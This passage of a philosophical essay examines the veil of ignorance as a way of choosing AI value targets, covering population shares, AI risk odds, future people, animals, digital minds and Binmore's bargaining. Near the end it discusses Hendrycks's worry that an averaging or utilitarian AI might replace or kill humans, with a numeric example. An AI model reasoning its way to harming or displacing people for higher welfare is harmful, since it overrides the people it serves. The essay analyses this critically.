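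The same arithmetic also rewards fanatics. The 5 per cent may face no persecution and simply be unable to bear the thought of other people living differently. Intensity is no better evidence than a fallback that a view is correct. A movement might even increase its influence by teaching its members that compromise is unbearable. Applying maximin to satisfaction makes the problem worse, since a single person at −1,000 would block the plan.

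We could limit intensity by putting everyone on the same scale, with each person's favourite plan at 1 and least favourite at 0. With only two plans, this amounts to a majority vote, and the first plan wins by 0.95 to 0.05. This removes the fanatics' advantage, but it also removes the protection for victims of persecution, because the new scale treats both groups alike. Primary goods separate the two cases, because persecution takes away people's liberties and a neighbour's way of life usually does not. This seems to be the best reason for a thick veil over values, even though it serves Ana and Ben poorly.

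### Disagreement that survives the veil

Hiding people's interests may not be enough to make them agree. In *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014) argue that the veil removes disagreement that comes from self-interest but not disagreement that has deeper sources. They add that the remaining disagreement has a different structure. Disinterested parties can still differ about what would be best, even when they aren't seeking different things for themselves. Muldoon and colleagues conclude that models of consensus can show how to resolve a dispute behind the veil.

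In a well-known model of this kind by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, each person assigns a weight to everyone's judgment, including her own, adopts the weighted average, and repeats this until all the judgments are the same. We can apply it to two parties who score the plans in the main example by taking a weighted average of each plan's minimum and its mean. The first party puts a weight of 0.2 on the minimum, so she prefers R, which scores 41.3 to P's 40. The second puts a weight of 0.8 on the minimum and prefers P. They aren't arguing for their own advantage, because neither knows who she is.

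If the first party gives the second's judgment a weight of 0.2, and the second gives the first's a weight of 0.4, the weights they put on the minimum after one round are 0.32 and 0.56. After two rounds they are about 0.37 and 0.46, and with further rounds both converge to 0.4. At that weight P wins, with 40 to R's 36.

The outcome depends on how much they defer to each other. If the first party gave the second's judgment a weight of only 0.02, they would settle on about 0.23 and choose R. Her stubbornness would then give her an advantage similar to the one a fallback gives in a bargain. The method is fair only if each party honestly sets the weight to match how far they trust the other's judgment. Hiding the parties' interests from them removes one motive for dishonesty, but it does not make either of them less stubborn.

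A Rawlsian could reply that a thick veil also hides the parties' moral beliefs. But the parties still need some standard for ranking liberties against income or deciding how cautious to be. Gabriel does not specify one, so two of his parties could disagree about either question.

### How many people hold each view

We can try to measure how many people hold a view, but not the correct weight for the worst off. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) started from statements people had written about the principles AI should follow. They used a language model to break each statement into separate principles, then grouped similar ones by a method designed to keep different groups' values represented.

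The results of such a survey depend on the question. Bell and colleagues found that when people explained why they preferred one AI response to another, they mostly mentioned directness and helpfulness. People mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often when they described in general how AI should behave. Bell and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention a principle that a model already follows, or one that matters only in rare but serious cases. Surveys can therefore measure population shares, but only roughly.

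There is a moral reason to hide them anyway. A party who knows that 95 per cent of people share a religion can gamble on belonging to it. If the minority's loss in the earlier case were 900 instead of 1,000, the plan would have an average gain of 2.5, and she would accept it. Rawls wanted to prevent such gambles with people's liberties.

If the parties do not know the shares, however, they cannot tell whether a plan harms one person in twenty or half the population. They can still apply maximin, which does not use the shares. If they instead apply the principle of insufficient reason and give the two views equal chances, the plan is worth −425. But if we divide the majority into 19 denominations of equal size, making 20 views in all, the plan is worth 2.5 again. The decision would then depend on how we count religions, which has nothing to do with how the plan treats anyone.

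Assigning equal chances to people instead of views avoids this difficulty but remains controversial. Buchak, for example, proposes a rule that gives extra weight to the lower positions. Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable and that her rule is less general than she hoped.

Whether to hide the share of people who hold each view should probably depend on what the parties are choosing. A religion's size should not matter much when they decide whether a system may suppress it, but there is no harm in their knowing that most people like short answers when they decide how long the system's answers should be.

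### The odds of different AI outcomes

A party behind the veil does not know who she will be or how the technology will turn out. A new plan, T, releases a powerful system early. Everyone gets 80 if all goes well and 0 if it goes badly wrong. P still gives everyone 40 for certain. A party who maximises her average payoff prefers T as long as the chance of failure is below a half.

Under T, everyone faces the same risk. Ana can't use the odds to benefit herself at Ben's expense, so hiding them wouldn't make the choice more impartial. People who expect to profit from an early release might convince themselves it is safe, but a veil over identity already removes that motive. If the theorist hid the odds as well, the parties could not tell a 1 per cent chance of disaster from a 60 per cent chance, and maximin would lead them to choose P in both cases.

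The odds can also differ between people. Robinson describes Derek Leben's proposal that self-driving cars handle an unavoidable crash in the way self-interested people would agree to if they did not know how they would fare. Suppose one manoeuvre gives the passenger a 10 per cent risk of death and a pedestrian a 30 per cent risk, while another gives each of them 22 per cent. The parties must know these figures to choose, and the veil needs to hide only which person they are. Averaging selects the first manoeuvre, where the mean risk is 20 per cent, and maximin selects the second.

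For advanced AI, the theorist may not need to hide the odds, because nobody has reliable ones. If informed people put the chance that T fails anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, T's average lies between 72 and 32, and the parties cannot tell whether it beats P. Rawls thought maximin was rational for parties who cannot estimate probabilities, can live with the guaranteed minimum and could not accept the worst that could happen under the alternatives. The first condition is realistic for AI outcomes but much less so for population shares, which the parties don't know only because the theorist hides them.

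A party can be cautious about outcomes without giving priority to the worst-off people. She could judge each plan by its worst outcome and still average over the people she might be. She would reject T, whose worst outcome leaves everyone at 0. But if the results of P and R were certain, she would choose R for its higher average of 46.7, leaving Cleo with 20. Deep uncertainty about AI therefore supports choosing technology carefully, but it doesn't show that the system should put Cleo first.

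The second condition is also doubtful for AI. P guarantees 40 only by assumption. In practice, a cautious plan might fail too, or might leave time for somebody else to release a dangerous system. If every plan could end in extinction, maximin ranks them all equally. The parties would at least have to judge which plan makes extinction least likely, which they might be able to do without exact probabilities.

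Whether the third condition holds depends on the system. A failure that killed everyone would certainly be unacceptable, but an assistant's irritating manner would not be, so Rawls's argument gives the parties no reason to apply maximin in that case.

### General facts about people and AI

Rawls's veil hides the history of the parties' own society, and Neuman reviews critics who think it hides too much. A person who has to forget her race may also have to forget what racism does to people. The parties might then design a system around the circumstances of a dominant group and consider it neutral.

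The remedy is to give the parties such facts in a general form. For instance, Neuman notes that language models may perform differently across dialects. Parties who know this can require a system to serve all speakers equally well. No party can use the fact to favour herself, because she doesn't know which dialect she speaks.

The parties also need to know what kinds of values developers can build into a system. Gabriel warned that this may depend on the technology. He thought that a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward, would be easier to align with a maximising theory such as utilitarianism than with one based on rights. Parties who believed this might choose the average because it was easier to implement. This may be less of a concern now than in 2020. Bell and colleagues describe several ways to train language models on a written constitution,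 which can contain principles such as respect for human autonomy. But writing a right into a constitution is easier than guaranteeing that a model will always respect it.

Without facts of this kind, the parties could agree on little more than vague principles. Gabriel cites research showing that codes of AI ethics converge on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differ substantially on what these principles mean, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Two parties might both endorse fairness when one means unbiased procedures and the other means who gains and loses.

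Someone has to decide which claims about AI to give the parties as facts. The companies that build AI systems know the most about them, but they also have a stake in which claims are chosen. Hiding the parties' identities from them does not correct for bias in the information they receive.

### Whether Gabriel's conclusions follow

The parties would surely rule out actions that benefit nobody, whichever rule they used. But this would exclude few actions, since even a fraudulent message benefits its sender.

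The parties would also want safety, other things being equal, but it is hard to say how much benefit they should give up for it. Parties who thought T had a 10 per cent chance of failure could all sincerely favour safe AI, yet those who maximised the average would release the system early and those who used maximin would refuse.

The argument for human control also needs an assumption about what the parties want, because a party behind Gabriel's veil does not know whether she values autonomy above everything else. She might believe that protecting animals matters more and see human control as an obstacle to it. Rawls could answer that freedom is useful for almost any plan of life, but it would still matter who is in control. If Ben's company controls the system, Ana is no freer than if nobody did, so the parties would have reason to ask for shared or accountable control.

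The case for putting the worst off first is weaker still, as Gabriel's cautious wording suggests. Harsanyi's chooser shows that not knowing one's wealth is not enough to justify that priority. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no probabilities for who they might be. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, object that he begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group.

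Gabriel's prediction has experimental support. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, found that people behind a veil chose principles favouring the worst off more often than people who knew their position. But they attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to attitudes to risk. The participants seem to have drawn on moral views they already held, whereas Gabriel's imagined parties do not know their own moral beliefs.

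His distributive principles also differ. Someone who objects only to inequality might prefer giving everyone 30 to plan S, which gives Ana and Ben 90 and Cleo 39. A prioritarian would choose S, since all three do better. The strongest version, which requires AI to benefit the world's poorest people, seems too demanding as a test of every system. A navigation app for one Norwegian town isn't misaligned just because it does nothing for them. Rawls applied his principle to a society's basic institutions, and the closest equivalent in AI would be the rules for the industry as a whole, or for a system powerful enough to shape everyone's prospects.

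### Justifying the result to the people it affects

In *A Matter of Principle?*, which Gabriel (2025) presented at an Oxford seminar, he and Geoffrey Keeling argue that AI systems should be aligned with whatever principles result from fair processes. They expect these principles to be complete and to vary with the context. They reject the view that a system should simply follow human intentions, and also the common view that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties at once, and that both ignore the need to justify its behaviour to the people it affects, who may hold different beliefs about value.

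A veil could be one such process, but public justification requires more of it than Gabriel's thought experiment did. If a hospital's AI system moves a patient down the waiting list, she has a claim based on her actual condition. Telling her that the rule was not designed to favour anyone helps, but she may still answer that she never agreed to it, and that the imaginary people who did knew nothing about her beliefs.

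Robinson makes both parts of this reply. She argues that a decision based on hypothetical agreement can be completely insensitive to the views of the people it affects. Those people can also disagree about how to design the veil, what the parties would choose and how much their choice matters, so the original dispute continues in a new form. She therefore treats hypothetical agreement as a first step, which may dissolve some disagreements before another method is used for the rest. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours making AI accountable to the people it affects. The paper argues that people accept many decisions by unelected officials because the officials answer indirectly to democratic institutions and give reasons that others can challenge.

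Rawls lifted the veil in stages. Once the parties have chosen the basic principles, they learn more about their society and choose a constitution, then laws. Judges and officials then apply the laws with full knowledge of each case. The designers of an AI system could do the same. They could hide people's views, and how many people hold each one, while the parties choose basic protections. They could reveal the numbers when the parties choose rules for a particular medical system, and let the system consider a patient's condition when it applies those rules to her.

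The table compares the effects of hiding each kind of information on its own.

| Information | Bias that hiding it removes | What the parties then lack | Rule that hiding it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their identity and power | Parties favour their own position or use their fallbacks | Claims based on their own contribution | Any impartial rule, including averaging and maximin |
| Their moral and religious views | Parties build their own values into the system | Aims, especially for the future as a whole | Rules about primary goods, with protection for basic liberties |
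| How many people hold each position or view | Parties gamble on belonging to the majority | A way to tell a small group's loss from a large group's | Maximin, or an average that depends on how we divide up the views |
| The odds of different AI outcomes | Very little, if the veil already hides identity | A way to tell small risks from large ones | Choosing the plan with the best worst outcome |
| General facts about people and AI | Parties rely on a briefing that may be biased | A way to predict what a principle would do | None in particular, and mostly vague principles |

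## Deciding who could turn out to be behind the veil

A chooser behind the veil needs a list of those she might turn out to be. So far, the list has been Ana, Ben and Cleo. Suppose a plan would raise each person's welfare from 40 to 45 but cut a farm animal's from 10 to −50. If the chooser might be any of the three people, her average rises from 40 to 45 and she accepts the plan. If she might also be the animal, her average falls from 32.5 to 21.25 and she rejects it.

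The parties cannot choose the list from behind the veil, because they can't be uncertain who on the list they are until there is a list. Parties who know they are human would vote to leave the animal off the list, since that gets them 45 instead of 40, and parties who might be the animal would vote to keep it on. Either way, they would confirm the list they started with, so the designers have to draw it up on other grounds.

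### People alive at the launch

The shortest defensible list for an AI's value target is everyone alive when the system starts running, roughly the list in Kosoy's proposal. These people definitely exist, the designers can ask most of them what they want, and some of them could block the project. But the cut-off date is hard to defend, because a child born a week after the launch may live under the system for longer than almost anyone on the list, and the chooser would have no reason to protect her.

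Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that harming people who don't exist yet matters morally even though they can do nothing for us or against us. He imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. On his view, then, the date can't be defended by saying that future people are unable to help or harm us. He also rejects counting harms for less the later they happen. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

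### People who do not exist yet

Rawls relied on his extra assumptions about saving to protect later generations. He rejected the idea of a meeting of everyone who will ever live, let alone everyone who could live, because he thought it stretched the imagination too far.

Part of his theory even seems to give a reason to exclude future people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he followed David Hume in holding that questions of justice arise among people who have roughly similar powers and are vulnerable to one another. Later generations cannot harm earlier ones, so one could conclude that justice does not cover future people. Brian Barry attacked this account of when justice applies, and McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, judged the attack successful.

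Who the chooser could turn out to be matters a great deal when humanity's survival depends on a sacrifice. McMahan discusses a case by R. I. Sikora in which the survivors of a nuclear war are sterile and have lives barely worth living. They could raise a large generation of test-tube babies who would live quite happily, but doing so would make their own lives worse. A chooser who could only be a survivor would refuse, while one who could be anyone living under the plan she picks would accept, because people would be much better off on average. McMahan warns that the threat of extinction may influence our reaction to the case, and that the sacrifice would make the survivors' own lives no longer worth living.

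Designers who want to include future people cannot list them in advance, because who is born will depend partly on what the AI does. Parfit argues that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them within about a month of when they did. A powerful AI system would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After several generations, two different plans for the system might lead to populations with nobody in common.

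Future people are awkward to include in a bargain, because someone who would not exist without the agreement has no fallback. A veil of ignorance can still work if every plan leads to the same number of people. The chooser can then compare places instead of particular people, and prefer the plan whose places are better, whoever fills them. When plans lead to different numbers of people, she also has to know whether she is certain to have a place.

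### Whether the chooser is certain to exist

Suppose an AI system's choices will lead either to a small future, with 10 people at a welfare of 60 each, or to a large one, with 100 people at 50 each. A chooser who is certain to exist prefers the small future, 60 to 50. Now suppose she has an equal chance of getting each of 100 places, and an empty place means she never exists, which counts as 0. The small future fills only 10 of the places, so its expected welfare for her is 6. The large future's is still 50, so she now prefers it.

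The figures 6 and 50 are the total welfare in each future, 600 and 5,000, divided by the number of places. With 1,000 places they would be 0.6 and 5, and the ranking would stay the same. So when the population can vary, Harsanyi's observer maximises the average only if she knows that she will exist, and otherwise maximises the total. Harsanyi favoured the average, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) lists him among the defenders of that view, which it describes as "often discussed but rarely endorsed".

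Supporters of both rules appeal to the veil. The blog post *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues that behind the veil we choose a society we will belong to, and that the method cannot work if we must also consider infinitely many people who will never exist. A commenter on *Reframing Average Utilitarianism*, responding to a similar argument, says the veil should also hide whether we exist. On this view, our chance of existing is 10,000 times greater in a world with 10,000 times as many people.

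If the chooser had an equal chance of being each of infinitely many possible people, her chance of existing in any finite population would be zero, and all such futures would be worth the same to her. She can avoid this problem by considering only the places that at least one available plan would fill. The more basic disagreement is about whether she should assume that she exists, and impartiality does not seem to settle it. McMahan reports that the philosopher L. W. Sumner derived the total rule from a contract by changing features of the set-up. McMahan thinks both derivations rest on implausible assumptions.

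Each rule has consequences that are hard to accept. A chooser who is certain to exist would prefer a future with a single person at 61 to either of the futures above. A chooser who maximises the total would prefer 6,000 people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, to 100 people at 50. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Rawls's parties know that they exist, so the total rule is against their interests. McMahan points out that its implications also look wrong to people who are not thinking of their own interests.

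A different rule could avoid both results but would probably bring problems of its own. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies to AI objectives a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that no consistent ranking of populations meets all of these conditions:

- Some population of people with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with very low positive welfare.
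- Adding people with positive welfare, while also improving everyone else's life, does not make a population worse.
- If we add enough badly-off people to a well-off group, the result is no better than the same number of people all living at a given level in between.
- If two populations are the same size and have no inequality, the one with higher welfare is better.

We can see the conflict by starting with the population of very good lives from the first condition. We improve those lives a little and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Together, these changes make things no worse. Next, we put everyone at a level slightly higher than the newcomers', which is also no worse if there are enough newcomers. Finally, we raise everyone a little but keep their welfare very low. This last population is better than the original, which the first condition rules out.

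The total rule breaks the first condition, and the average rule breaks the second. For example, if we raise the 10 people in the small future to 61 and add 90 people at 40, the average drops from 60 to 42.1.

### What non-existence is worth

Counting non-existence as 0 is also a choice. Suppose a future fills n of the N places, the average welfare in it is a, and never existing is worth c to the chooser. The future is then worth

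c + (n/N) × (a − c)

so she ranks futures by n × (a − c). If c is 0, this is the total. If c is higher, she has what *Population Ethics*, a survey of the main theories, calls a critical-level theory, which counts only welfare above a baseline. In the example, she switches to the small future once c passes about 48.9. A positive baseline avoids the repugnant conclusion but breaks Arrhenius's second condition, because adding people with lives worth living can make a population worse.

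| What the chooser assumes | Small future | Large future | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will exist | 60 | 50 | Small |
| She might not exist, which is worth 0 | 6 | 50 | Large |
| She might not exist, which is worth 49 | 50.1 | 50 | Small |

Some philosophers deny that c can have any value. Jan Narveson objected that setting c at 0 equates a person who is neither happy nor unhappy with someone who was never born and has no identity. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* finds the idea that existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing metaphysically problematic. The objection is a particular problem for Harsanyi, because an empty place has no one whose preferences his observer could adopt.

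McMahan answers Narveson by redefining zero as the value of a life that is neither better nor worse than no life. Non-existence contains no welfare, good or bad, so we can count it as 0 without attributing a condition to anybody. He claims only that benefiting a person by conceiving them is not obviously impossible. His definition would give the chooser a usable figure only if people can judge whether a life is better than none, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

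The chooser could instead treat existence and non-existence as incomparable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that this conflicts with other plausible principles. It can be illustrated with two lotteries over two possible people. In the first, a coin toss decides which one of them will exist. In the second, it decides whether both or neither will. Each person has an even chance of existing in either lottery. If the lives in the first lottery are made slightly better, that lottery offers both people better prospects, so it should be the better one. But if adding a person always produces an incomparable outcome, a world with one of them is neither better nor worse than a world with both or neither. The first lottery would then be better even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the second.

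Someone who rejects comparisons with non-existence could accept this strange result, or deny that a merely possible person has prospects. Either way, they would still need a way to choose between the small future and the large one. If an AI system's decisions will affect how many people live, its designers have to give it some ranking of futures with different populations, even if they never state a value for c.

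### Animals

Animals are a different problem, since we know they exist. Rawls left them out because he based equality on what he called the two moral powers: the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life, and a sense of justice. Animals lack at least the sense of justice, so they could not take part in society on terms that everyone accepts.

Rawls's veil hides wealth because nobody does anything to deserve being born rich. Critics can argue that it should hide species for the same reason, since nobody does anything to deserve being born human. Cows cannot negotiate or keep agreements because they lack the moral powers, but it is less clear why those powers should determine whose suffering counts. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities may also lack them, and few of us think a chooser should ignore those people.

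The veil can include animals even though nobody could have been a chicken. Ana could not have been Ben either, and a veil requires us only to judge a position as if it might be our own. The practical difficulties are more serious. Harsanyi's observer needs to know an animal's preferences between lotteries, and Rawls's primary goods, such as income and freedom of conscience, are of little use to a hen. If there were 20 farm animals for every person, a chooser with an equal chance of being any of them would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being human. Maximin gives priority to the worst-off position, which would probably be an animal's, so an AI system might have to put that animal's welfare ahead of everything people want.

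Including animals can change decisions that do not affect them. Suppose 1,000 animals will live at 10 each in either future. The average is then 10.5 in the small future and 13.6 in the large one, so including them makes a chooser who is certain to exist prefer the large future. McMahan finds the same effect with people from the past. In his example, adding a million of them to the average reverses the choice between a group of 100,000 new people at 5 and a group of 1,000 at 50. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether to have a child depends partly on how well off people were in the Stone Age. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) also notes that an average utilitarian's decisions depend on which population she cares about.

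Designers who leave animals off the list can still count people's concern for animals. The chooser would then weigh Ben's objection to farming, because she might turn out to be Ben. But the animals would get only as much protection as people wanted for them. If Ben stopped caring, the chooser would have no reason to object to a plan that left the animals at −50.

### AI systems

The case for including animals rests on their capacity to feel. An AI system might have the moral powers Rawls requires without feeling anything, so his criterion could include it and exclude a cow. If the criterion is instead having welfare, the cow qualifies, and the AI system qualifies only if its existence can go well or badly for it. Excluding systems that can suffer would repeat the mistake critics say Rawls made with animals, while including systems that feel nothing would take resources from people without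 benefiting anyone.

Including only beings of similar power among those we could turn out to be is dangerous, because people who exclude weaker beings on these grounds would have little basis to object if stronger beings later excluded them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs far more capable than people would gain little from cooperating with us, just as people rarely deal with ravens on equal terms. He worries that such AIs might leave humans out of their social contract for the same reason that people imagining themselves behind a veil rarely consider that they could be a cow.

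Digital minds also raise a problem that animals do not, because the owners of digital minds may be able to copy them cheaply. Suppose Ana runs one digital mind that shares her preferences and fares exactly as she does under each plan. With four possible identities, the average becomes 40 for P, 52.5 for Q and 42.5 for R. Q replaces R as the plan with the highest average, though maximin still picks P. Choosing by average now gives Ana 80 instead of 30, an advantage she could buy much as she might buy a better fallback.

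The designers could stop this by closing the list before anyone has a motive to make copies, but that would exclude minds that come later, including human children. They could also have all the copies of one mind split a single share of the chances. That would remove Ana's advantage, but if a thousand copies each suffered separately, their suffering would count no more than one copy's.

### Whether an averaging veil would replace people

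Hendrycks also warns about what the parties might choose if AIs did include humans behind the veil. He thinks a Rawlsian contract could be good for humans, since it would protect the worst-off. But he notes that, according to Harsanyi, the parties would maximise average wellbeing. He calls this outcome utilitarian, and he has already argued that a utilitarian AI might replace all biological life with digital life, because humans take up space and energy that could produce more pleasure in another form.

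The argument about space and energy concerns total pleasure, so it does not apply to average pleasure. Suppose the small future is human, the large one is digital, and both use the same resources. The digital future has over eight times the total welfare, but a chooser who is certain to exist still prefers the human one because its average welfare is 60 rather than 50. She would favour replacing humans with digital minds only if she might not exist, or if the digital minds had better lives.

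Suppose each digital mind has a lifetime welfare of 80. An AI system can let 10 people live out their lives at 60 each, alongside 900 digital minds. Or it can kill the people halfway through their lives, leaving each with a lifetime welfare of 30, and use their resources to run 100 more digital minds.

| Measure | People live | AI kills the people |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 72,600 | 80,300 |
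| Average over everyone who ever lives | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| Average over survivors only | 79.8 | 80 |

Killing the people raises the total, and it also raises the average if the dead aren't counted. McMahan describes the standard objection that average utilitarianism implies we should keep killing people with below-average lives, and Parfit's reply that the average should include everyone who ever lives. If the chooser counts everyone in this way, she spares the 10 people, but only by a small margin. She would still prefer them to have no children, since each new person at 60 would lower an average close to 80. Hendrycks's fear is therefore justified in a less violent form, in which people die out and better-off digital minds replace them.

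Even this conclusion assumes that digital minds have welfare we can compare with ours, and that the list includes minds that do not yet exist. It also assumes that the chooser treats risks as Harsanyi's observer does, and that no rights limit what the AI may do to raise the average. Rawls's equal liberties would rule out killing the 10 people and probably protect their freedom to have children.

Hendrycks suggests a different safeguard, a "moral parliament" in which simulated delegates for several moral theories negotiate and vote. In his example, the Kantian delegates object to killing but do not insist on making people happy. They agree to maximise human wellbeing, and in return the utilitarian delegates agree not to replace humans. This might well protect people, but it is a bargain, so it brings back the problem of the disagreement point.

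## Checking whether the agreement holds once people know who they are

Ana, Ben and Cleo may agree that R is the fairest value target while each imagines being any of the three, but Ana will know that she is Ana when the system is built. A veil of ignorance is suited to justifying a value target, which means showing that people have good reason to regard it as fair. It may be no help in getting the target adopted, which requires giving those who could block it a reason to go along.

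Dworkin (1973) argued in *The Original Position* that if a group had agreed in advance on how to settle its disputes, that agreement would be a powerful argument for settling them that way later. But Rawls's parties never actually agreed to anything, and Dworkin did not find it obvious why an agreement that people would have made should carry similar weight.

### What Ana will accept

A participation constraint requires that each party whose cooperation a plan needs does at least as well as its fallback. Suppose the three can still act only together, Ben and Cleo have fallbacks of 0, and Ana has a fallback of 35. R gives her 30, so she refuses it. If the parties maximise the average, they choose Q, Ana's favourite, because it has the higher average of the two remaining plans. If they use maximin, they still choose P, which gives her 40. But if her fallback is above 40, she rejects P too,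 and Q is the only plan all three can accept, whichever rule they used behind the veil.

The disagreement point therefore decides the outcome again, though Ana needs a better fallback to get Q. In Nash's bargain, her fallback must exceed 16. With the constraint, it must exceed 30 if the parties average and 40 if they use maximin.

The jump from R to Q is so large partly because there are only three plans. If Ben could transfer some of his benefit, he could give Ana 5 of his 90 units, and she would accept R with the average unchanged. A lottery would do almost as well. With a 90% chance of R and a 10% chance of Q, Ana expects 35, Ben 84 and Cleo 20, for an average of 46.3. But if the draw selects R, Ana gets 30, which is less than her fallback of 35, so she will walk away unless something binds her to the result.

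The parties could allow for this behind the veil. If they knew that one of them would have a fallback of 35, but not which one, they would expect R to lead to no agreement and an average of 11.7. They would then prefer Q or P, and they would all have approved the concession to Ana without knowing who would benefit. This treats her fallback as a limit on what is feasible, like a shortage of computing power. But if her 35 comes from a rival AI system that a law could restrict, parties who judge by the average would rather have the law and keep R.

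### Gauthier's objection

Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes hold that a contract has to appeal to people as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this tradition assumes people are primarily self-interested. David Gauthier, who belongs to it, tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that such people can have reason to accept moral limits on pursuing their interests.

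Gauthier started from situations in which everyone does worse because each person pursues their own interest directly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 2. Gauthier recommended becoming a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps to a fair joint strategy with others who are disposed to do the same.

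His parties know who they are and what they have. An argument that persuades only someone who has forgotten these things gives Ana no reason to comply now that she remembers them. She may admit that she would have chosen R behind the veil and still ask why she should give up 5 units for it.

Gauthier excluded from people's fallbacks any advantage they gained by making others worse off, so Ana could count her rival system if she had built it herself but not if she had stolen Ben's designs. This answers part of the complaint against threats, but it does little for people who have nothing to offer. If Ana and Ben could build the system without Cleo, and leaving her out made her no worse off, neither would have a self-interested reason to give her anything.

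### Binmore's bargain behind the veil

The economist Ken Binmore shares Gauthier's worry about compliance but keeps the veil. In *Social Contract I* (1989), Binmore identified three difficulties with Harsanyi's argument. One was explaining why anyone should feel committed to a contract negotiated in the original position. He later set out his own version in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008). It involves two people, Adam and Eve, and proceeds as follows.

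1. Adam and Eve start in a state of nature, which gives each of them a certain utility if they make no agreement.
2. Behind the veil, two negotiators each have an even chance of being Adam or Eve. They know both people's preferences, and they can agree on one arrangement if the first negotiator turns out to be Adam and another if he turns out to be Eve.
3. Each negotiator values a deal by averaging what he would get in the two roles. This requires a rate of exchange between Adam's utility and Eve's, and Binmore assumes for the moment that both negotiators use the same one.
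4. They bargain as Nash's theory predicts, with the state of nature as their disagreement point.

Because the negotiators have the same prospects, ending up in the state of nature if talks fail would be equally bad for both, and Nash's solution gives them equal expected gains. They maximise these gains by choosing the arrangement with the highest total utility, so the result is utilitarian if someone will enforce the deal.

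Binmore's *Natural Justice* gives an example of what happens without enforcement, which Ślepowroński reproduces in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. These are their gains over that outcome at the three places that matter, counting a unit of utility the same for both.

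| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 576 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 600 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 576 |

If they bargained face to face, they would settle on place 7 under Nash's rule. Behind the veil, with enforcement, they choose place 8, where each expects to gain 26. But the negotiator who turns out to be Eve gains only 16. Without an enforcer, she can ask to go back behind the veil and toss again, which would raise her expected gain to 26.

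The same thing happens at place 7, where she gains 20 and another toss is worth 25. At place 6, each negotiator gains 24 in either role, so neither has reason to toss again. Rasmusen (1995), in a review of Binmore's work, describes a fair outcome as a set of conventions from which no one would appeal.

Suppose that Adam's utility is x and Eve's is y, that they get a and e in the state of nature, and that U and V are the weights that put their utilities on a common scale. With enforcement, the negotiators maximise

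U × x + V × y

and without it they maximise the smaller of

U × (x − a) and V × (y − e)

The second rule resembles Rawls's maximin, but Binmore reaches it without assuming that people are unusually cautious. He thinks Rawls would have been a utilitarian if he had used ordinary decision theory and still assumed that people would keep the agreement. In his view, equality follows from taking the strains of commitment to their logical extreme and assuming that people will keep only self-enforcing agreements.

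But Binmore's rule equalises gains over the state of nature, whereas Rawls's depends on how well off people end up. If we apply Binmore's rule to Ana, Ben and Cleo, with all fallbacks at 0, it picks P. Once Ana's fallback passes 20, her gain under P is smaller than Cleo's gain of 20 under Q, so the rule picks Q. Applying the rule to three people goes beyond Binmore's argument, which leaves out groups of three or more because some members might form coalitions. Still, the example shows that a veil can produce an egalitarian rule that rewards people for having a good fallback.

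Power also affects the outcome through the rate of exchange. Binmore thinks people learn their standards for comparing one another from their culture by imitating those who do well. He argues that these standards gradually shift until the fair outcome matches the one people would have reached by bargaining face to face. In the example, if people come to regard three units for Adam as equal to two for Eve, the egalitarian rule moves from place 6 to place 7. Social evolution would then "leach out all moral content" from the original position, and fairness would make a difference only to new problems for which the standards have not yet adjusted.

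Ślepowroński concludes that Binmore's theory fails to justify egalitarian policies and could even undermine them, partly because it relies on a sense of fairness that works in small groups to guide large-scale reform. That objection applies to choosing an AI's values, which is far from a small everyday problem. The argument about standards also gives designers a reason to be careful about basing interpersonal comparisons on existing attitudes. If a society already treats Ana's gains as more important because she is powerful, those comparisons will restore the advantage that the veil removed.

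### Whether a sense of justice is enough

Rawls assumes that people want to treat one another as free and equal, and he expects this, not self-interest, to hold them to the agreement. Kis explains that the parties lack interest in one another only within the thought experiment. Once the veil lifts, people use the imagined agreement to test what treating one another as free and equal requires. If the parties chose P, which gives Ana 40, and her fallback is 45, a Rawlsian would tell her to accept the 40 because P is fair and she cares about fairness.

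According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an imagined choice gives real people reason to comply only to the extent that they can share the reasons behind it. Behind the veil, Ana chose P because she might have been Cleo. She now knows she isn't, so that reason applies to her only if she thinks Cleo's position should matter to her anyway.

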